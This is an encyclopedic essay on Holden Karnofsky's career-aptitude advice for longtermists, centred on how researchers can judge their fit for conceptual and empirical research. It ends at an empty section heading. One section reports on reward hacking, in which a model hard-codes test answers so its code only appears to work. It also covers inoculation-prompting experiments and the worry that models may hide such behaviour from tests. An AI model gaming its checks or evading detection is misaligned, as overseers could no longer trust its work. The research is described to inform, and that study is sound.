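# Holden Karnofsky on conceptual and empirical research as career aptitudes

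## The 2021 post and its research aptitude

Holden Karnofsky is an American AI safety researcher and former foundation executive. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld, a colleague from the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends the most effective ones it can find. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He was running it in June 2021 when he posted "My current impressions on career choice for longtermists" on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that what people do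 now can affect how those lives go.

Karnofsky's 2021 post advised people who wanted to work on longtermist causes but could not count on finding a job that did so directly. Few such jobs were open to recent graduates at the time. He explained why that August in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published as Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (2021). Longtermists had plenty of money, he said, but no long list of things they were confident they wanted people to do, which made it hard to hire. The shortage of jobs has since eased. By January 2024 Karnofsky, in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, was pointing readers to openings at the UK AI Safety Institute, the large AI companies and elsewhere, many of them suitable for people who knew little about AI risk.

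### Aptitudes, paths and causes

Career advice in effective altruism often started from a cause, such as AI safety or pandemic prevention, or from a path (a planned route to a particular role, often in a particular cause or organisation). Karnofsky suggested starting from an aptitude, a kind of work that a person can get good at in many jobs, inside or outside effective altruism, and can carry from one cause to another. He offered this as one framework to use alongside the others.

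In the interview, Karnofsky explained the difference with two hypothetical project managers. One hopes to pick up skills that will lead to a project management job at an effective altruist organisation. The other has no particular job in mind and is trying to get good at project management and find out whether it suits them. Twenty years later, effective altruist organisations have all the project managers they need, but an AI company outside the movement has an unusual new job that gives a good manager a say in some of the key issues. Both people may be equally able managers by then, but the first was following a plan that came to nothing, while the second kept checking whether to stay with this kind of work or switch. Karnofsky chose how the story ends, so it illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it.

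Karnofsky lists nine aptitudes: building and running organisations, political and bureaucratic work, conceptual and empirical research, communicating ideas, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security, and academia. He admits that the last two are more or less career paths rather than aptitudes. He told Wiblin and Harris that someone who wants to be an economics professor should get a doctorate in economics, and that his framework has nothing to add to that advice.

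Karnofsky's main reason for starting from aptitudes is that people can learn fairly early whether they are any good at one. Someone a year into a government job can ask colleagues for feedback and look at how fast promotions are coming. This is evidence of their fit for government work in general, so it stays useful if they later change their mind about which cause matters most. A year of success on a twenty-year plan is much weaker evidence of how year fifteen will go. A person who insists on one cause may get no evidence at all, because so much depends on whether that cause has a vacancy. When Wiblin asked why he believed aptitudes were easier to judge, Karnofsky said he was not really sure. He had imagined himself starting a career under each framework and noticed that with a cause or a path, he would have trouble knowing what to do differently from one year to the next.

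Karnofsky also thinks most people's best guess about where they will be in ten years is wrong, and he pointed to his own history. He took an early job at a company that forecast economic events because he wanted to be able to do that, though he didn't know what he would use it for. He learned things there that he later needed to build an organisation around vague, difficult research questions. He said that if he had gone into AI at twenty-three, he would have missed deep learning, the approach behind modern AI systems, and spent his time on frameworks that proved not very useful. His wife, Daniela Amodei, learned to manage people at technology companies before she moved into AI. Things worked out for both of them, and Karnofsky said he had formed his views mostly by looking at people who were doing great things and asking how they got there. That method will miss anyone who spent ten years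 on an aptitude and never found a use for it.

Karnofsky thinks the differences in impact within an aptitude "probably mostly" swamp the differences between aptitudes. On this view, an outstanding manager will do more for the long-run future than a researcher who is barely holding on to a job, even if research is in theory more valuable. In the interview he argued more carefully that some causes and roles may well matter far more than others, but people can act on this only to the extent that they can predict which ones will matter when their own careers peak. He doubts that these predictable differences usually outweigh the variation in how good people become at their work. Talent has to be predictable too, since a wide spread in ability doesn't help someone who has no idea how good they will become. The argument therefore depends on his earlier claim that people can find out early what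 they are good at.

It also applies only to the aptitudes on his list, or to others of similar value. Asked about the limits, Karnofsky imagined a person who could either barely complete a doctorate in AI or become the best basketball player in the NBA. He would recommend basketball to that person, but AI research in almost every less extreme case. He also thinks there are real differences in impact between the nine aptitudes. He declined to rank them because his estimates would be "pretty wild guesses" that depended on his current views about causes and on a world that could change quickly.

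Some people will build an aptitude but never get a job that bears directly on the long-run future. Karnofsky thinks they can still do a lot of good by donating, interesting the people around them in longtermist ideas, and staying ready to leave a comfortable job if their skills are needed. He would often expect such a person to do more good than someone who does a top-priority job badly.

### Two rules and a warning

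One of Karnofsky's two rules of thumb for choosing among aptitudes is "Minimize N", where N is the number of people employers would rather hire for a given kind of work than the person choosing. By this rule, someone who would rank fiftieth among managers and five-thousandth among researchers should manage. His informal version is to do what one will succeed at. N doesn't account for the number of jobs, so ranking two hundredth is excellent among software engineers but worthless in a field with twenty posts. Karnofsky makes up for this in the interview, where he warned people away from some careers in entertainment because so many people want the work that employers can treat any one of them as replaceable.

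The other rule is to take one's intuitions and feelings seriously. Many people know by instinct what kind of work they want to try next, and Karnofsky thinks estimates of impact usually should not override that instinct. He does not claim that such instincts are correct, but getting good enough at something to be in professional demand takes years of effort, and people are more likely to keep that up if they enjoy the work. He also expects most good careers to include jobs that turn out differently from what the person pictured, and he thinks people learn faster from such experiments when they follow their curiosity. They may end up in work that has little to do with what first interested them.

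He ends by discouraging readers from following any advice, including his, if that means making a radically different decision because of what they think someone else would want. Advice-givers easily miss important facts about a person's character and circumstances, and he is even more nervous about writing for strangers on the internet. He would rather readers use the post as a source of points to weigh for themselves.

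### Research on core longtermist topics

Karnofsky gives extra space to the aptitude he calls "conceptual and empirical research on core longtermist topics", because he knows it fairly well. The work consists of helping to reach correct conclusions on questions that affect what effective altruists should do. He gives these examples:

- Which causes are the most promising to work on? (Making the case for longtermism itself counts as work on this question.)
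- What probabilities should people assign to the possible arrival dates of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, and to the various existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential?
- What do historical cases suggest about how to grow the effective altruism community?
- Which changes in policy would do most to reduce existential risk?
- How should funders divide money between possible grantees, and between giving now and giving later?
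- Which jobs should effective altruists be most encouraged to aim for?

Karnofsky names Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as examples of people with the aptitude. Both helped develop the case for prioritising existential risk and AI safety. He also includes most researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research centre at Oxford, and at Open Philanthropy, where he thinks the people who choose grants could count too. His last example is the staff at 80,000 Hours who work out what it should recommend.

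Other people at 80,000 Hours work out how to present its recommendations, and Karnofsky assigns them to a different aptitude, communication. He does the same with people at think tanks whose main job is to make existing ideas persuasive to policymakers. In his view, people with the research aptitude share the aim of getting the answer right, rather than better explaining an answer that others have reached. He recognizes that one person may do both, as Bostrom did when he wrote *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, and he says the two aptitudes often go together in effective altruism.

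The aptitude covers two quite different ways of working: conceptual research, which advances mainly by argument, definition and analysis, and empirical research, which advances mainly by data from history, statistics or experiments. Karnofsky says very little about the difference. He notes in one sentence that some people with the aptitude do mostly conceptual or philosophical work and others mostly empirical work, and in the same sentence he separately distinguishes people who generate new hypotheses from people who compare existing options. He distinguishes conceptual from empirical work again in his advice on what to study. For conceptual questions, he considers philosophy, mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics especially promising. For more empirical questions, he favours economics because it makes people fluent in quantitative social science, and he adds that history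 and political science could also be useful.

Everything else he says about the aptitude covers both kinds together, including the milestones and time limits he suggests for judging progress. There is some reason for this, since his example questions do not divide neatly between the two. Some depend mostly on argument, such as the case for longtermism, or mostly on evidence, such as how past movements grew. Others need both. Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive requires data on the technology's progress and a decision about what would count as transformative. Dividing a budget between causes requires facts about what each grant might achieve and a way to compare preventing a malaria death with slightly reducing the chance of human extinction.

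Karnofsky calls the aptitude one of the hardest to succeed at because it tends to require a very high degree of self-direction. The researcher has to pick a question, decide how deep to go and keep working with little outside pressure, whether estimating the odds of nuclear war or writing about the moral standing of future people. Karnofsky does not claim in the post that empirical work gives clearer signals of success. Empirical questions can also grow, as an example in one of his footnotes suggests. Someone who asks how likely a nuclear winter is this century soon needs to know how likely a nuclear war is, how much particulate matter a typical weapon throws into the air, and whether countries might use bigger weapons. Karnofsky expects most investigations of this sort to "balloon", and says that switching to a narrower sub-question can make the work more manageable. He is distinguishing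 questions by scope there, and conceptual questions can also be broad or narrow.

Karnofsky came a little closer to contrasting conceptual and empirical research in the comments, after a reader asked how a research career develops with seniority. He guessed that people who focus on answering questions would improve more steadily than people who ask new ones or have totally original ideas, some of whom might do their best work early. But this distinction doesn't separate empirical from conceptual research, since an economist can ask a new question and a philosopher can spend a career answering old ones.

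Karnofsky did write about feedback later that June, in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO*, which announced Alexander Berger's promotion to co-chief executive alongside him. He said it is very hard to know whether longtermist work is on track to have an impact, since some of its key premises probably won't become clear for decades. He thought the foundation's work on global health and wellbeing was more likely to show recognisable results within about ten years. This comparison is between causes, so it treats all research on longtermist topics as having poor feedback, however much data the researcher uses. Karnofsky drew the contrast between kinds of work later, most clearly in an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

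## Why progress is harder to judge in conceptual research

Researchers improve by finding out whether their work is any good and doing the next piece differently. Someone testing whether a new training method makes an AI model cheat less can count how often it cheats before and after, but someone arguing that future people matter as much as present ones has to ask other people whether the argument is good. Their feedback is a real check when they spot a contradiction or a factual error. When they disagree about whether a premise is plausible, though, they can usually only argue further.

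Conceptual work also lacks clear signals earlier in the process, when the researcher is deciding what to ask and how far to pursue it. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky describes problems so vaguely defined that he can't say exactly what he is trying to do or how he will know when he has done it. His examples include working out for himself, without relying much on experts, which charity to support and whether civilisation is declining. He could spend his life on any small part of such a topic, so much of the work is deciding what to skip. He has no stable rule for that, and he keeps changing his mind about the goal.

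### GiveWell's first ranking

Karnofsky's example comes from GiveWell in 2007, and he warns that he reconstructed it from memory. He and Hassenfeld had invited charities to apply for $25,000 grants, on condition that GiveWell could publish their applications. After they picked a winner, Karnofsky started writing a web page to explain what the ranking meant, and he expected this to be easy.

Karnofsky first wrote that GiveWell had looked for the charity that saves the most lives per dollar. It clearly hadn't found that charity, since he had no idea how to compare the applicants with, say, cancer research organisations. He then tried claiming that the winning charity could rigorously prove its results, but reread GiveWell's summary of the evidence. All the reports came from the charity itself, and neither its sales figures nor its surveys showed whether it was having an effect. It might have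 been using subsidised prices to take customers from other sellers. GiveWell was more confident about charities it had ranked lower.

He claimed much less in his next version. He wrote that GiveWell had decided, more or less arbitrarily, to focus on saving lives in Africa, and that it had emailed 107 organisations, heard back from 59, chosen 12 finalists and liked Population Services International best. He could defend all of this, but he couldn't see why anyone would want to read it.

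Karnofsky then thought of describing the top charities as the ones with "verifiable, demonstrated" impact. To defend that, he wanted to check that the 48 charities that had not taken part didn't have good evidence on their websites. He got through six in the first hour and expected the whole list to take eight. Then he came to a water charity that had a map of its wells and cited research on whether wells save lives, and he had to decide whether that counted. Two weeks later he had read a lot of bad papers on wells, iron supplements and community health workers, and had covered only ten more charities. He gave himself one more week to finish, and at the end of it he was 60 percent of the way through the list.

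Karnofsky was mostly reading data, but he got stuck on conceptual questions, such as what should count as proof of impact and what GiveWell was trying to claim. He was posing the question and answering it at the same time, with no recognised standards to meet and no peer reviewers used to this kind of work. He could lose weeks defending a claim he might have avoided by rewording a sentence. He later called the ranking GiveWell published "actually pretty bad". The version of GiveWell that began to satisfy donors a few years later had none of the same top charities and very little of the same method.

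In a follow-up, *Useful vices for wicked problems*, Karnofsky advises people to interrupt themselves often and keep checking their plan with an engaged colleague who has done similar work. Hassenfeld often played this role for him at GiveWell. With these checks, a researcher can hear an objection the same day instead of after a month of reading. But the feedback is still a colleague's opinion, and a colleague who shares the researcher's assumptions may miss the same mistake.

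A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested, without really endorsing the idea, that finding good global health charities isn't a wicked problem. One could use existing research and quick rules of thumb to pick the best treatments, then find charities that provide them and could do more with more money. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had supposedly arrived at the Against Malaria Foundation this way, much faster than GiveWell. The philosopher Peter Singer had also made recommendations that seemed not much worse than GiveWell's. The reader added that GiveWell may have had better grounds for its choices, and that Karnofsky's description of wicked problems may apply more strongly to subjects such as AI forecasting.

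Karnofsky disputed the examples. He believed that Giving What We Can had relied on GiveWell when it chose the Against Malaria Foundation, and that Singer had generally not recommended GiveWell's top charities until GiveWell did. He granted that a quicker method often gets someone part of the way, and thought Giving What We Can had been first to recommend another charity, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. But he argued that the details matter more as more money depends on them, and that charities can more easily game a quick process. It is easy to check who recommended a charity first, but harder to establish how much better the slower method's choices were, because that depends partly on the same judgements about evidence that had held Karnofsky up in 2007.

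### AI safety in 2016 and 2025

By July 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, an AI company that his wife co-founded, and he thought feedback in AI safety had become much better. He told 80,000 Hours that the field had been frustrating to work in around 2016, when AI systems were not yet capable enough to be interesting to study. People working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, mostly theorised, wrote research agendas for others to pursue, and struggled to design experiments that might be informative. He called it "almost all conceptual work". The main alternatives were raising awareness and building a community, and people doing these couldn't tell whether they were succeeding either.

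Open Philanthropy funded this sort of work and had the same trouble judging its own work. Karnofsky said that telling someone they had done a good job only expressed an opinion, and that this made it hard to build a good workplace culture.

Karnofsky thinks much of the work is now like an ordinary job, in which people have a defined task, a boss and an organisation behind them, and can see whether what they tried worked. He calls this "well-scoped object-level work". He expected little from alignment research when he was funding it, but now he wants to "shovel people into it". His marriage gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic, and he said his list of projects covered only what he happened to know about from inside an AI company. But researchers elsewhere also run such experiments, including some on his main example.

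In Karnofsky's account, researchers got AI systems worth experimenting on at the same time as tasks became narrower and people got managers. Narrower tasks and managers don't make results measurable. One project he recommends is deciding how AI models should behave, such as when they should do what a user asks and when they should protect the user's long-term interests. Someone can finish a document on this and get it approved, but the approval is still an opinion about a conceptual question.

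### The reward-hacking example

Karnofsky's main example of work with a visible result concerns reward hacking, in which a model does whatever will convince its graders that it has completed a task. A model asked to program an app might write the expected answers into the code, so that the app only appears to work. One remedy is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is fine, and tell it the opposite once people are using the model. This is meant to stop training from reinforcing cheating against instructions. Karnofsky said this "apparently somewhat works".

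In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested a version of this. They trained a small language model on programming problems whose sample solutions all cheated. Each problem included one test, and the solutions passed it by writing in the right value instead of computing it. In some training runs, the researchers added an instruction, such as one asking for code that works on the given test and fails on everything else. They then dropped the instruction, gave the model new problems, and ran its programs on the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a program as correct if it passed all three, and as a reward hack if it passed the visible test but failed the others.

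Models trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems than models trained without it. Four instructions that had nothing to do with cheating worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing. Researchers doing this work find out whether an idea has failed, no matter how much their colleagues liked it. In another of the paper's experiments, on models that agree too readily with users, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction far less effective, which researchers could hardly have learned by discussion.

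Karnofsky added that a model caught reward hacking less often in tests may only have become better at avoiding detection. He thought researchers could put some bounds on how much this was happening because the models of 2025 were unreliable and limited. This argument becomes weaker as models improve.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models trained with this kind of instruction did about as well on tests for broader bad behaviour as models that had never learned to reward hack. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that such good scores can mislead. The researchers studied models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then behave badly in unrelated conversations too. Changing the training instruction removed the wider problem on standard test questions, but the problem returned when prompts resembled the instruction,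 including some with the opposite meaning.

In a related experiment, they trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with recipes for poisoned fish. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

These models were not hiding reward hacking, so the results don't confirm Karnofsky's specific worry, but they do show that a model can keep a behaviour that no longer appears in tests. It took another experiment to reveal this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) later found that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produces. More experiments can correct a misleading result, but only if someone suspects that the standard questions are the wrong ones.

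Researchers may also be unable to measure what they most want to know. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, because it would be unsafe to put the system where it could do serious harm to see what it does. Researchers have to measure stand-ins such as honesty, and they need judgement to decide whether a stand-in is good enough and which lines of research are worth pursuing.

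### Forecasts and historical estimates

When Karnofsky wrote about empirical research in 2021, he was thinking mainly of quantitative social science and history. *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* discusses engineers' work on alignment under a different aptitude, software engineering. The feedback he praised in 2025 comes from experiments that someone can change and rerun, and much of the research he had in mind in 2021 doesn't provide that kind of feedback.

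If a researcher estimates a 10 percent chance of nuclear winter this century, nobody can score the forecast for decades, and even then a single outcome will provide little evidence about whether 10 percent was a better estimate than 2 percent. Someone who makes a hundred forecasts about the coming year can compare their probabilities with what happened, but skill at those forecasts may not carry over to the rest of the century. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a social movement grew because of its student groups can look for more records but can't rerun history without those groups.

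These researchers still have more evidence to judge their work by than someone arguing about the moral standing of future people. Others can check their sources and repeat their calculations, and new data may show that they were wrong. But the forecast a funder would act on can be badly wrong even when the figures and arithmetic behind it are correct.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a distinction that fits these cases better, sorting research by how people can check it. The easiest research to judge aims to raise a number, such as a model's score on a test. In "normal science", researchers have to interpret experiments or check mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks they have done this fairly well. He calls research conceptual if people have to judge it by thinking and arguing alone, before experiments or formal methods can help, and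 he sees much more persistent disagreement about research of this kind. Einstein's work on relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research by this definition because others could check it through its predictions and mathematics. Predicting the long-run future is, because people have to judge the predictions before they can see what happens. Carlsmith also thinks economics is harder to judge than most sciences, since economists often can't run controlled experiments.

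Carlsmith calls his picture highly simplified, and it rests on his impression of how well different fields have done. It supports Karnofsky's contrast for experiments on AI models, but it classes as conceptual some research that the 2021 post called empirical. Research can also move from conceptual to empirical. Some theories about how AI systems might deceive their developers became testable once the systems were capable enough.

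A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The reader looked up how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed, found very different numbers, and imagined someone trying to make sense of them without any conceptual work. In the comments, Carlsmith was happy to say that what ultimately matters is how easy research is to verify, and he named experiments and formal methods among the most important things that make verification easier.

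### Who can tell whether a researcher is succeeding

Poor feedback is a problem for the aptitude framework because Karnofsky's main argument for it is that people can find out early whether they are good at something. He told Wiblin in the 2021 interview that people who aren't "all the way in your headspace", and don't share all your unusual views, can tell you whether you are succeeding. That works for a government employee who is being promoted quickly, but someone who writes about the importance of the far future will get detailed comments mostly from people who already take the subject seriously.

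The 2021 post's signs of progress for researchers have this weakness. They include feeling that one has made several new and valid points, and getting agreement from a few people whose judgement one respects, but researchers decide whose judgement to respect. Karnofsky also says the leading organisations may be uninterested or defensive while other people take notice, so a poor reception from them is not clear evidence of failure.

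The conflict is smaller if the aim is to judge whether someone is good at research, rather than whether their conclusions are true. A reader who doesn't know whether an essay is right can often still see that it is clear and deals with the obvious objections. Carlsmith thinks philosophers agree reasonably well about which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers. Other economists can likewise tell an economist whether the statistics in a paper are sound, though nobody can yet test its conclusions about the next century. These judgments are still opinions, but they can come from people with no stake in the conclusion.

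Even an accurate judgment of someone's early work can be a poor guide to their fit for research. In 2007 a critic might have read GiveWell's first ranking, seen that it was bad, and told Karnofsky to find another kind of work. That advice would have been wrong, but this is clear only because GiveWell later succeeded. Someone with an equally poor first year and no talent for research could have had much the same evidence about their fit.

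## How to test one's fit for research

Karnofsky advises people who wonder whether they would be good at research to try some. People are poor at predicting how well they will do in a job, and employers aren't much better.

### What people can predict in advance

80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* takes its figures from a 2022 reanalysis of about a century of studies on how well hiring tests predict job performance. Structured interviews, in which employers ask about traits they have already decided the job needs, had the highest correlation with performance, at 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. They therefore account for about 18 percent of the variation in performance. The correlation was 0.33 for short samples of the work, 0.24 for questionnaires that match people's interests to jobs, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer forms an overall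 impression.

80,000 Hours treats unstructured interviews as the closest equivalent to going with one's gut, though the comparison is loose because an interviewer is judging a stranger. Its better argument against gut feeling is that chess players develop good intuitions by playing many games and soon finding out who won, whereas people make only a few big career decisions, wait years for the results, and face a job market that keeps changing. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends testing one's fit in steps, starting with a few hours of reading, followed by conversations with people in the field, a project of one to four weeks, and only then a commitment of months. This mostly fits Karnofsky's rule about trusting one's instincts, because he uses instinct to choose what to try next, not to predict how it will go.

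*Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)* is a 45-to-60-minute worksheet for students and people early in their careers, loosely inspired by Karnofsky's 2021 post. Users name the problems they think longtermists most need to solve and the skills that would solve them. They then imagine having the right skills in five years, and list what they are good at now. Finally, they choose which skills to develop, how to test them with little effort in the next few weeks, and whom to ask for advice. Most of the exercise is the kind of introspection that 80,000 Hours distrusts, but the last step encourages users to try something.

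People can also misread what a trial tells them. In *Test fit for roles / job types / work types, not cause areas*, freedomandutility (2023) objected to university students using research projects to find out whether they suit a cause. Someone who dislikes laboratory work on pandemics will probably dislike laboratory work on meat substitutes too, but might enjoy researching pandemics at a computer. The post lists philosophical and quantitative research as separate styles. If that is right, someone who struggles with an essay on the moral standing of future people has learned little about their fit for statistics, and Karnofsky's single research aptitude needs at least two tests. One commenter thought the cause matters more in law, where drafting a treaty on AI is very different from suing over the treatment of animals.

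### Studying a question alone

The test in the 2021 post has three steps. The person picks a question that matters to effective altruists and studies it deeply enough to form an inside view, meaning one based on their own reasoning rather than on what others believe. They write it up with what Karnofsky calls reasoning transparency, so readers can see the basis for each conclusion and how confident the writer is. Then they post it on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, a related site, and discuss it with whoever responds.

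People can test their fit for research without being hired first. Working alone is a realistic trial because the job itself demands so much self-direction. Karnofsky expects few to succeed, so he suggests treating the trial as a way to see whether the work is enjoyable, interesting or useful, rather than as a bid for a job. The view they write about doesn't have to be original. In his experience, people who write out even a widely accepted position in detail often discover where they are confused.

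He also suggests some starter exercises, and they differ in how much anyone can check afterwards:

| Exercise | What someone can check later | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on a site such as Metaculus, with an explanation | Whether the event happened and, over many forecasts, whether things the person called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time | Whether the reasoning was good or the person was lucky |
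| Fact posts, which build an answer from raw data | The sources and the arithmetic | Which facts matter |
| Reviews of academic papers, for example on a medical question | Whether the papers contain what the reviewer claims, and sometimes the results of later trials | How far to trust weak studies |
| Critiques of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates | Errors in the figures and formulas | How to compare saving a life with raising someone's income |
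| Critiques of longtermist writing, such as a chapter of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* | Misquotations, contradictions and factual errors | Whether the premises are plausible |

Forecasts give the clearest answers, but they leave out a large part of research, because someone else has usually chosen the question and defined what counts as an answer.

### When to stop

The 2021 post has little to say about giving up early. Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) fills this gap with a series of tests for people who want to work on questions about AI, such as how hard alignment will be:

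1. Imagine having the whole of tomorrow free to work on the question. Anyone who can't picture what they would do can stop here.
2. Read just enough to start. It is reasonable to stop if the reading is unpleasant, if the key texts still make no sense after several tries, or if the reading keeps growing without bringing the work any closer.
3. Spend a day on the question. Stop if this produces less than two hours of focused work, and another couple of tries go the same way.
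4. Spend four weeks on it, with at least 60 hours of focused work. That is three hours per working day.
5. Spend several months on a rough draft that argues for at least one useful point.

Karnofsky turns to feedback from other people only after the fifth step. He expects most people to drop out during the first three steps, none of which requires leaving a job.

The early steps test whether someone can do this work at all, which is much easier to find out than whether they do it well. A person who can't make themselves work on a vague question will learn this within weeks, even if their ideas are good. But someone who happily spends 60 hours on a bad argument may pass. Those hours are supposed to produce progress, which is hard to judge in one's own work, as Karnofsky found with GiveWell's first ranking.

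### The milestones and the clock

People who keep going can compare their progress with four milestones in the 2021 post. One is regularly putting in the time and producing writing, which Karnofsky expects to be the hardest milestone for many people. They can judge this fairly reliably from their own calendar and output, but meeting it doesn't show that their writing is valuable.

They should also feel they have made several points that are new, valid and reasonably important. This relies on their own judgment, and a beginner may think a point is new only because they haven't read the earlier work on it. Karnofsky's later advice makes this milestone less reliable. In *Useful vices for wicked problems*, he suggests treating "My take on this topic is valuable" as almost an axiom once the take has developed a bit. That may help someone finish a draft, but it is a bad frame of mind for judging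 the draft's quality.

Other people judge the remaining two milestones. At least several people who have thought seriously about the subject, and whose judgement the researcher respects, should agree with the work. Karnofsky counts upvotes, comments and private messages as evidence of this agreement. One problem is that researchers choose whose opinion counts. A post can also collect upvotes because its topic is popular or its author is well known.

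Finally, the researcher should be making connections that seem likely to lead to funding or a job. Such connections are stronger evidence of fit than upvotes, since the people involved may soon spend money on the researcher. But they also depend on how much money is available and whom the researcher happens to meet.

Karnofsky guesses that someone with an excellent fit would mostly reach these milestones after a year of full-time work, or after two to three years at one day a week. The part-time route totals only 0.4 to 0.6 of a full-time year. He attributes the difference to "background processing", meaning that ideas develop while the person is busy with other things. If both figures are right, someone working part-time would achieve about 1.7 to 2.5 times as much per hour as someone working full-time. Karnofsky calls the estimate a "very rough impression/guess" and gives no data on how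 long anyone has taken.

Time counts toward the estimate if someone sets it aside and intends to use it, even if they then do no work, because getting started is much of the difficulty. The estimate already allows for excellent researchers losing focus and working fewer hours than they planned. It doesn't cover how long a merely good researcher would need. Someone who hasn't reached the milestones after a year therefore has some evidence that they are not an excellent fit, but they might still make a useful researcher.

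### An example

Suppose an accountant spends every Friday estimating the chance of a nuclear winter this century. She begins with an outline that multiplies the chance of a large nuclear war by the chance that it would put a large amount of soot into the upper atmosphere, and then by the chance that this soot would severely cool the climate. Her first guesses, invented for this example, are 20, 30 and 50 percent, which give 3 percent overall.

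The question then grows, as Karnofsky warned it would. The soot depends on the size of the weapons, the choice of targets and how much of each city would burn. After ten Fridays she has dealt with one of eight sub-questions. *Useful vices for wicked problems* advises people to keep recalculating when they will finish at their actual pace, and at her pace the project would take eighty Fridays. She narrows it to how much soot a burning city would produce, lists her best guesses about everything else under "questions for further investigation", and publishes after six months.

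She has now produced something, and she thinks it makes one new point, which is that two published estimates differ mainly because their authors assume different amounts of fuel. A reader who studies fires agrees, and corrects an error in her units. Nobody has offered her money or work. She has reached the first milestone and part of the next two, and at least eighteen months remain of the time Karnofsky allows, so it would be early to give up.

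But the project tested something narrower than she set out to learn. Readers could check her work on soot, but nobody has checked the 3 percent, the number a funder would want. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky accepts that small pieces of research are good practice, but he sees a case for tackling the big question directly. Doing so makes researchers practise skipping details that don't affect the answer, which he considers one of the most important skills in this work. His example is a report that tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. It handled some parts badly, and other people then wrote reports on those parts. If the accountant wants to know whether she could do that kind of work, her next project should be a rough answer to the whole question.

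### Getting stuck and getting better

Karnofsky often spends eleven hours drafting a fifteen-page document and writes nothing for five of them. In *Useful vices for wicked problems* he describes setting aside a day for a project, playing video games for nine hours, and staying calm because his last five projects went much the same way and he finished them on time. A beginner has no such record, and by the 2022 test, three days like that would be a reason to stop.

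Karnofsky suggests that those who continue treat an early deadline as the date by which to set a better one. GiveWell meant to publish its recommendations on five causes by Thanksgiving 2007. He and Hassenfeld worked through the night and cut much of what they had planned, but they had no idea how much work was left. They published their recommendations on the first cause on 6 December and the last ones around the following May. Karnofsky is against trying to make up lost time by heroic effort, and would rather people made a little progress on 95 percent of days and in every week. If the next task seems frightening, he thinks it may be a bad idea that they should rethink.

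When a field has no agreed standard of rigour, he also judges a piece by how many hours a critic would need to show that its conclusion is badly wrong. He recalls that GiveWell kept more of its donors once a smart but uninformed critic would have needed about ten hours. A beginner could try this by giving a draft to a sceptical friend. The test won't prove the conclusion right, but it relies less on the writer's own opinion than the second milestone does.

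One reader wrote that Karnofsky's advice described a lot of what they were already doing, and that this made them more confident about continuing full-time alignment research. But recognising oneself in his description is weak evidence of fit, because both good and bad researchers get stuck.

A reader asked how a research career develops, noting that the blogger Scott Alexander seemed to be doing much the same thing as eight years earlier. Karnofsky replied that a year is probably enough to see "signs of life", but that people could take much longer to reach their potential. He expected many to take on vaguer and therefore more important questions over time, to reach good answers faster, and to explain them better. He expected some to hire and train others as well. If he is right, researchers who improve will move towards questions where success is harder to judge.

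### Applying for a job instead

Someone who wants to do empirical work on AI can now test their fit by getting a job. In 2025 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that most people who want to work on AI safety should list organisations, perhaps sorted by number of openings, and apply where they like the mission and the people. When several jobs seem like they could be the best, he would choose by personal fit, because estimates of their impact are too noisy to help. He didn't promise everyone would find a job. Those who do can learn about their fit from their manager's reviews.

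This is a change from his earlier advice. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, he warned that most of the roles he listed required more than taking instructions and applying narrow skills. He thought it better to stay out of AI and build skills elsewhere than to rush into a mediocre fit. The jobs he recommended in January 2024 had relatively clear goals. He mostly chose organisations with at least ten openings on 80,000 Hours' job board, as a rough sign that they were established.

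80,000 Hours recommends applying for many jobs, partly because applying tests one's fit: employers have seen many people succeed and fail. But a rejection may only mean that there were too many applicants, and the aptitude framework was meant to avoid depending on vacancies. Managers also judge how well someone does work that other people have chosen, so an employee with excellent reviews might still struggle to pick a question. Someone who made no progress in a year alone might do well with a manager and a defined task.

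Some of the organizations Karnofsky suggested in 2021 have since closed or changed their names. He suggested the Future of Humanity Institute for people who wanted to look for overlooked considerations that could change longtermists' priorities, and its Research Scholars Programme as a source of support for independent study, but the institute closed in April 2024. Open Philanthropy, which he suggested for people interested in grantmaking, is now called Coefficient Giving. His 2025 examples of useful work on where AI is heading came from Epoch AI, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which do mostly empirical research. People drawn to the more philosophical questions may have to start with self-study, which still requires only some free time and a place to publish.

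## How readers and career advisers responded

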